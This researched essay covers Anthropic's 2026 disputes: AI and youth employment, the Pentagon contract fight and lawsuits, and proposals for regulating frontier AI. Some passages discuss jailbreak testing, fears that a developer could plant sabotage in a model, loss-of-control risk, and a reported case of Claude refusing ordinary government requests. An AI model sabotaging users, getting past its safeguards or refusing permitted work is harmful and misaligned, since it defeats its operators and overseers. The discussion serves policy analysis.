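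Whether it does depends on the *elasticity* of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI lets each lawyer do ten times as much work, as in Amodei's example, and competition brings the price down to a tenth. With an elasticity of ε, sales rise by a factor of 10^ε, so the number of lawyers needed changes by a factor of 10^ε/10, or 10^(ε−1). At an elasticity of 1.5, the country needs about three times as many lawyers. At 1 the number stays the same, and at 0.5 more than two-thirds of them lose their jobs. If law firms keep some of the saving as profit, prices fall less and demand grows less.

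The Jevons argument depends on the market. People might buy far more software if it cost a tenth as much, but they wouldn't want ten times as many tax returns. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found both patterns in France. Employment grew with some uses of AI, such as IT security, and shrank with others, such as administrative processes. Overall, employment and sales rose at firms that adopted AI, which is encouraging, but a firm that grows may be taking customers from competitors who then cut staff.

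French firms' expectations are also inconclusive. The Banque de France (2026) reports that in the euro-area survey, heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. But the firms that Genre and Parpais studied expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. Both expectations could be right if growing firms are the ones that invest in AI.

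The argument helps beginners least, because when AI takes over 90% of a job, the remaining 10% is likely to be the part that needs experience. Lichtenberg gives the example of first-year lawyers whose document review disappears while the partners prosper. Amodei acknowledged that companies can choose between doing the same with fewer people and doing more with the same number, and that the second "requires creativity". He and Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, favoured wage support and government-funded retraining. Dimon's model was the help America offered workers after the NAFTA trade deal, though he admitted that this help hadn't worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

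### What has happened to young workers

Three detailed studies compare how young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI have fared since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Anthropic used the US government's monthly household survey to see how often people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in each kind of occupation.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then compared young workers in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

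The French study is *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published in October. It covers permanent contracts, the standard secure form of employment in France, in more than 1,500 occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers had a language model rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking into account expertise, physical presence and human contact. They then tracked hires and departures in official records up to March 2026.

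| Country and source | Ages | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Anthropic | 22–25 | Monthly rate of starting a job | down 14% | stable |
| US, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 22–25 | Number employed | down 11% | up 10% |
| France, Le Monde Informatique | 21–29 | New permanent contracts | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| France, Le Monde Informatique | 21–29 | Permanent contracts ending | down 23% | down 6% |

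The widely quoted 19% gap comes from the second row. Employment is at 89% of its 2022 level in the more exposed jobs and 110% in the less exposed ones, and 89 is 19% below 110. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

All three studies found much smaller effects among older workers and in total employment. Anthropic found no fall in hiring among workers over 25 and no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, although its method might have missed a rise smaller than about one percentage point. In the ADP data, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap in hiring in France shrank with age. French firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly from others in total employment.

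### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies count different things. The 28% fall in French hiring isn't directly comparable to the 11% fall in employment, because fewer French workers also left their jobs. If 100 young people used to join an occupation each year and 100 used to leave, the French changes would mean that 72 join and 77 leave. The occupation would lose five people a year, instead of the 28 it would lose if departures hadn't fallen. Young people trying to enter it would still face 28 fewer openings. Le Monde Informatique puts the drop at about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations.

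Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the American gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. AI would have this effect if companies preferred leaving posts empty to dismissing people. But an ordinary slowdown looks much the same, because companies stop hiring and employees stay in their jobs. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI removes the effect of a slowdown only if the slowdown affects both groups equally.

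To rule out other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computing jobs, and adjusted for rising interest rates and remote work. The gap remained each time. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports remote work as a rival explanation because it may weaken the incentive to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it as an assistant. That is their best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why rising interest rates would produce that pattern.

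But they present the results as descriptive, and the evidence has weaknesses. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and that some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI is best at what they learned from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

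Anthropic's result is weaker still. The 14% drop is only just statistically significant, and young people who don't start a new job may have stayed in their old one or gone back to university.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Canada. A Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, found that teenagers have suffered most, with unemployment above 20% by mid-2026. It attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Few teenagers work as analysts or programmers, so something other than AI must be hurting them.

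Another cause can hurt teenagers while AI hurts graduates, though. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have found it increasingly hard to get work in jobs highly exposed to AI compared with other jobs, while workers in both kinds of job lost or left them at similar rates. A study of Sweden's entire workforce shows how the two causes can coexist. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that the overall fall in job advertisements came mainly from a weaker economy, but that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs also fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer.

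AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career in occupations exposed to it. Nobody has measured how much of the gap AI caused, and the Swedish figure, which compares jobs within the same employer, is a third of the American one.

### How far the evidence is from the forecast

Entry-level office jobs would have to shrink by about 13% a year to halve in five years. In the American payroll data, the number of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3% a year since late 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, its effect would be between 5% and 6% a year, and the gap widened at roughly the same pace in the latest year as before. For the forecast to come true, the decline would have to be more than twice as fast. It could speed up if AI's effect follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, and models have improved a great deal since 2022, but these figures don't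 show an acceleration.

The labour economist Aaron Sojourner objected to a different part of the prediction. In 2025 Amodei had imagined an economy growing by 10% a year while 20% of people had no job. Sojourner told CNN that this would take a jump of about 30% in labour productivity, which he called "a wildly unprecedented vision", since computers had raised productivity growth to only 2–3% in the 1980s and 1990s. His arithmetic is right if the change happens in one year. Raising unemployment from 4% to 20% cuts the number of people working by a sixth, so for output to grow by 10%, each remaining worker has to produce 32% more. If unemployment rose over five years instead, with output growing by 10% each year, productivity would have to grow by about 14% a year, still several times the rate in the computer era.

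CNN also quoted the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who pointed out that there were once more than two million secretaries and predicted that AI would lead to new companies that raise total employment. Anthropic's own study gives a similar reason for caution, which is that a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad found about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it is too early to say even whether AI's total effect on employment is positive or negative, because AI replaces some workers and raises demand for others, and few firms have used it seriously for long.

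None of these objections disproves the forecast. Past technologies couldn't do most of what an office worker does, and Amodei argues that AI soon will. But he has offered no calculation that leads to 50%, so it is better to treat the number as a warning about the scale of job losses than as an estimate.

### The price of going slowly

Slow diffusion would give workers time. In the logistic example, adoption is fastest at the halfway point, where use rises by 25 percentage points a year at the higher growth rate and 12.5 at the lower one. If AI eventually removed half of entry-level jobs, in step with its use, the peak loss would be 12.5% of all entry-level jobs a year in the fast case and about 6% in the slow one. If people stay in a first job for four years, a quarter of the posts come free every year, so employers could avoid dismissals by filling only half of their vacancies in the fast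 case and three-quarters in the slow one. School and university leavers would bear nearly all of the loss either way, but they would lose half as many openings each year in the slow case.

The same delay hurts the companies that sell AI. Four years after reaching 10%, the slower technology has about half as many users as the faster one, but payments for data centres are still due. Slower adoption also postpones the gains that Amodei expects to pay for the disruption, including any AI profits that governments might tax.

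His remedy for distrust has the same problem. If only real cures will win people over, they won't trust AI until those cures arrive, and he told Patel that even a brilliant AI's discoveries would have to go through manufacturing and regulators. The COVID vaccines, which governments treated as an emergency, took a year and a half to reach everyone. In France, young people are already finding fewer permanent jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, while more than two-thirds of firms using AI have yet to see a productivity gain.

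## The dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons

By the time Amodei had lunch with Thornhill, trust had also broken down between Anthropic and the US government. Amodei was happy to sell AI to the armed forces for most purposes, but he didn't want it "turned on our own people", as the interview's headline put it. The only uses he objected to were mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved, and he wouldn't drop these objections even to save his military business.

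### The contract and its two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin sets out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

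Anthropic's rules for military customers were already looser than its ordinary ones. Soldiers and spies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* adds that the company's usual bans on weapons work and destroying critical infrastructure didn't apply to these customers. But the terms had always contained the two exceptions.

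Those exceptions were only promises, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. If officials broke the terms, the company would probably find out from a leak, if at all.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal military platform, and the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exceptions. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

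### Why "lawful" doesn't settle the question

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). If so, a contract that forbids both would not stop the military from doing anything it wants to do. But "mass surveillance" has no single legal definition, and some of what Amodei meant by it is legal.

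In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. But phone apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data and didn't think it needed a warrant. An agency could combine this data with browsing records and public posts to work out where someone worships, which doctor they see and which protests they attend.

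Until recently, most people were protected because profiling them took too much work. If an analyst needs an hour to build one such profile, profiling a million people would keep 500 analysts busy for a year. If a model could build each profile for 50 cents, the whole job would cost $500,000, without any change in the law. Anthropic argued similarly in the negotiations that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

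The Pentagon had a better answer on weapons. Nonzero reports that an official said Pentagon regulations already keep human judgement in decisions to kill, which would make Amodei's clause unnecessary. But the Pentagon can rewrite its regulations without Anthropic's consent, which it would need to change a contract.

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rested mainly on reliability. If a system that tells fighters from civilians is right 99% of the time and scans a town of 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it will pick out 99 fighters and 99 civilians. Half of its targets will be civilians. A person who checks each target has a chance to catch those errors.

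### The raid, the ultimatum and the designation

In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir, a defence software company, how the military had used Claude in the raid, and Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir took the question as disapproval. Scientific American notes that Anthropic denied meaning it that way. Amodei assured the Pentagon that he did not object to that use. But the incident alarmed officials, who now suspected that a supplier might second-guess them during a military operation.

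Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second implies that the military needs it.

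Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. That night Michael accused him on X of having a "God-complex", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for those, like the Pentagon, that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban prevented a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

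Michael dated his four-page risk assessment 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

American law describes a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Congress had foreign attacks in mind when it passed the first such law. In heise online's *Anthropic CEO calls Pentagon's actions "retaliatory and punitive"*, Amodei says that no American company had received the designation before. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Inquirer that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, the solution was "to cancel the contract".

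### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how to use lawful military tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes fighter jets doesn't choose their missions, and if every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have to consult a dozen contracts before giving an order. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

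Michael told the court that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic may have thought of this as flexibility, but a general who had to wait for a company's permission would consider it a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that an essential supplier who keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty the military can't plan around.

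Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right not to sell Claude for two purposes, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. That is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist. If one company had the only model good enough for a vital task, it would be making a decision about national defence by refusing to sell.

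Elections are also a weaker safeguard against surveillance than against most bad policies, because a government that can monitor its opponents closely may be able to stop them from winning. This is the best reason for someone outside government to insist on a limit, though it supports a legal limit at least as strongly as one in a company's terms of service.

### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI at first seemed to side with Anthropic. Sam Altman told his staff on 26 February that OpenAI would push for the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and more than 100 Google employees asked their company to do the same (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page carried a headline saying OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon.

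In a memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it "straight up lies". The memo leaked, and the government later used it in court as evidence of hostility. Hegseth had told Amodei that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. Hegseth and Altman can't both have given a full account, unless OpenAI raised those concerns only in the last few days.

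Google and Elon Musk's xAI already supplied the new military network. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's refusal changed which companies served the military, but its effect on what the military may do with AI depends on how far OpenAI's safeguards bind the Pentagon.

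### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, the Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, and each required its own case. The main rulings so far are:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
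| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

On 17 April, nine days after the second ruling, Amodei met senior White House officials, who wanted to discuss how the government might use Mythos. The meeting took place at about the time the interview appeared. Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive", but they didn't end the dispute. By the end of the month Hegseth was calling Amodei a "lunatic", according to The Australian Financial Review's *Pete Hegseth Calls Anthropic’s Amodei a ‘Lunatic’, Defends Pentagon AI Use* (2026). In June the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's best models.

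In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond first. She relied partly on the government's statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and according to Michael's assessment, the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

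She also found that Michael's main technical fear was unfounded. He had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But a copy installed on military systems doesn't change, Anthropic can't reach it, and the military tests every new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

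The fear of a planted weakness in an American model isn't absurd, since tests can't rule one out any more than they can in a Chinese model. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic would plant one, and its officials were trying to sign a contract with the company the day after designating it.

Lin sided with Anthropic only in part. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

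The appeals court in Washington, however, sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, and that the president and defence secretary must balance the competing dangers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

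The built-in restrictions are weaker evidence than they seem. In the case Lin describes, staff at the Centers for Disease Control were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

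Lin better explains why the government acted. Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, which gave the Washington court a narrower reason to uphold the decision. In April the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against interfering with military supplies during an active conflict.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it for their other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured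 the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The contract was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation threatened much larger losses. Over a hundred alarmed business customers contacted Anthropic, and the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Lin suspended most of the measures in March, which spared Anthropic the largest losses. Anthropic listed its shares in November with the case unresolved, which Thornhill had doubted it could do.

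### Arming democracies with a tool that keeps improving

Amodei still supports some military uses of AI. When he rejected Hegseth's terms, he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Fortune (2026) reports that he told CBS Anthropic had been the first AI company to work with the military in a classified setting. He has also suggested that democracies could use Mythos to help "dissolve" authoritarian regimes, which goes further than defence. He doesn't reject autonomous weapons on principle either, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy".

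Amodei accepts aggressive uses of AI against foreign autocracies but wants firm limits on its use at home. However, both uses rely on much the same abilities. A model that can map an enemy's networks and sort through intercepted messages could do the same to a domestic opposition, and Anthropic couldn't see it happening.

Amodei's belief in scaling makes the wording of such a contract more important. In February, during the negotiations, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his "country of geniuses" might arrive in one to three years. Anthropic's two-year agreement was due to run until mid-2027. If he was right, permission for "all lawful uses" could soon have covered models far more capable than any the negotiators had tried. But Hegseth could use the same forecast to argue that the more powerful AI becomes, the riskier it is for a government to let a company decide when to withhold it.

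Better models would also affect the two red lines differently. If Amodei objects to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude makes too many mistakes, his objection weakens as Claude improves, and he would eventually have to drop it or find another. Another possible objection is that soldiers can refuse an order to fire on their own people, while a fleet of obedient drones would do whatever its controller ordered. The objection to mass surveillance grows stronger as models improve, because a better model can profile more people in more detail for less money.

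Anthropic alone can't stop the Pentagon for long from using AI for surveillance or for weapons without human control. The Pentagon had three other suppliers within months, and it could also use open-weight models, which no company can withhold. Congress could restrict what agencies do with data they buy and require human control of weapons, and those rules would apply whichever model the military used.

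## Regulating AI like cars and aircraft

While Anthropic was suing the US government over its military contract, Amodei was asking Washington for stricter AI regulation. Lapshin and Kotova report that in the April interview he compared the tests he wanted to checking that a car has brakes, airbags and seat belts, and suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could write the standards.

In the United States, though, a carmaker can start selling a new model without government approval, while an aircraft maker needs that approval first.

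### Cars: certify first, recall later

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates car safety in the United States. The process has four steps:

1. The agency writes safety standards, such as how quickly a car must stop and how well it must protect its occupants in a crash.
2. The carmaker tests its own cars, certifies that they comply and puts them on sale.
3. The agency buys some of those cars and tests them itself.
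4. If the agency or the maker discovers a safety defect, the maker has to tell owners and repair their cars free of charge.

For AI, a standards body would publish tests, such as one for whether a model refuses to help build a biological weapon. The developer would run the tests, certify the results and release the model. An agency would check some models after release, and a recall would mean adding a safeguard or switching a model off.

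This system is quick, and it suits cars because a defect usually shows up in a few crashes before it can cause many more. A model that helped someone release a dangerous virus might do most of its harm before anyone considered a recall.

### Aircraft: approve first

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets involved much earlier. The maker of a new airliner agrees with the FAA which requirements apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. It then submits calculations and carries out ground and flight tests. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

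Under this system, an AI developer would agree on tests with a regulator, hand over the model and wait for a decision. The developer would have to apply again for any major change. Certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, while Anthropic announced three leading models in about five months, so an AI regulator would have to work far faster than the FAA.

Approval is also only as reliable as the information the regulator has. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing added software called MCAS that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it was too high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees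 at a time instead of 0.6, but didn't tell the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements about these changes.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives later found that Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

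An AI regulator could easily end up depending on developers in the same way. Most of the people who understand the leading models work for the companies that make them. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Amodei explained why he now wanted binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June. He wrote that the dangers were too vague to legislate against in 2023 and 2024. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort while serious risks went unlisted. The company therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Mythos convinced him that the risks had arrived. He took the FAA as his template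 and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards.

The details are in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to deal with four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Their main duties would be to:

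- test their models for all four risks, and publish a summary whenever they release a substantially more capable model
- publish a report on the remaining risks at least every six months
- report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days
- regularly bring in an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company, starting within six months of the law's enactment

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models, and publish its own conclusions, including whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic worries that companies would look for a lenient evaluator, so it suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

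The security rules would protect model weights, because a thief who copies them escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers would have to guard against outsiders and their own staff, hire people to attempt break-ins, and tell the government what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. Evaluators with access to less restricted versions of a model would need comparable security.

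Anthropic is less definite about who should be able to stop a release. In the options it offers, a government agency could act if a developer skipped its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

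This goes well beyond the interview, where Amodei talked mainly about tests and standards. It would also make the Frontier Model Forum an unlikely evaluator, because AI companies fund it, though the Forum could still help write the standards. Ma reports that in August Amodei supported creating a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA and must obey it, and a government agency supervises it.

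Despite the comparison with the FAA, much of Anthropic's framework looks more like car regulation with a compulsory inspector. The developer tests its own model and doesn't need a certificate before releasing it. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which could be nearly six months old, and the company may have released a stronger model since. Anthropic says lawmakers could start with a lighter version and tighten it later, so a legislature could adopt much of the framework without creating anything like an FAA for AI.

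The thresholds may also become outdated quickly. At the recent pace of efficiency gains, a developer needs only a tenth of the compute to match a given model about 15 months later. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on ability may eventually make more sense. Until then, a company with little revenue and a modest research budget could release a dangerous model without any of these duties. That gap doesn't fit well with Amodei's call in July for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

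### What aviation has that AI lacks

Cars and aircraft have decades of crash records. Investigators can usually establish which part failed, and regulators can check whether a new rule reduced deaths. For AI, people don't agree on what to count. A model that explains a software flaw may have helped an attacker, a maintainer or a student, and the developer may never learn which.

Aviation also has a way to estimate very rare failures. American rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. MCAS lacked this protection because it relied on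 a single sensor.

Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Developers use several layers of protection, such as training a model to refuse and running a second program to block dangerous requests. But these layers don't fail independently, because an attacker searches for a request that gets past all of them.

Testing the whole system gives much weaker assurance. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Suppose they spent 3,000 hours and each hour had the same chance of success. They could then be 95% confident only that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours on average. A hundred attackers each working ten hours a week could still find and share one every week on average.

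AI models are also general-purpose. Regulators know roughly what people will do with a car, but the same AI model may write software, give medical advice and plan experiments. Anthropic makes this more manageable by covering only four risks, but a model could then pass every test and still do serious harm of another kind.

A recall can be much easier for AI than for cars. A carmaker has to persuade owners to visit a garage, and many never do, whereas Anthropic can switch off Claude for everyone within hours. But no one can recall a model whose weights are public, so approval before release matters more for such models.

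Anthropic admits that evaluating frontier models is a young discipline and that mature independent evaluators don't yet exist. OpenAI published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises that proposal for the same gap, because it describes how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure danger or who would assess it.

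One partial solution also comes from aviation and other dangerous industries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* recommends *safety cases*, in which a developer makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outside reviewers then look for weaknesses in the argument. Safety cases don't require a settled test for every danger, but the reviewers must know enough to spot what the developer has left out.

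Amodei expects that the comparison will eventually no longer fit. He wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and would then need stricter controls than he has proposed.

### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, thinks this approach would hobble American companies. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office Americans associate with long waits. He predicted that models would queue for approval while China carried on without the same limits. He also accused Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which a company gets rules that suit it and keep competitors out.

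The DMV licenses drivers and registers vehicles, so it is a poor comparison for an agency that would test new designs. (The closest thing AI has to a driving licence is Anthropic's system for deciding which security professionals can use its models with fewer restrictions.) But Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable. In his essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he fears that a surge in AI-invented drugs would overwhelm the agencies. A badly staffed AI regulator could have the same problem.

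Kahn replies that plenty of regulated industries thrive. Restaurants must follow food-safety and labour rules, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them. Most people accept vehicle inspections, and he thinks regulation isn't the main reason the car industry is concentrated. He also points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

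Large passenger jets are a better comparison than restaurants, because opening a restaurant costs very little compared with building a frontier model. Boeing and Airbus make most of those jets. But the cost of compute already limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, as Amodei has acknowledged, and it would do so without any regulator.

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down leading developers and help smaller ones. The exemptions support his claim, at least for the smallest companies, but a company just above the threshold would be worse off. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

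The New Republic's writer wants stringent regulation but objects to Amodei's role in it. She compares AI companies to the oil producers that endorsed a climate agreement before the 2015 Paris talks but kept lobbying against rules they disliked. In her view, Amodei and Altman stand to profit from rules that protect their companies, and claiming special insight into AI lets them present themselves as the only people who know how to control it.

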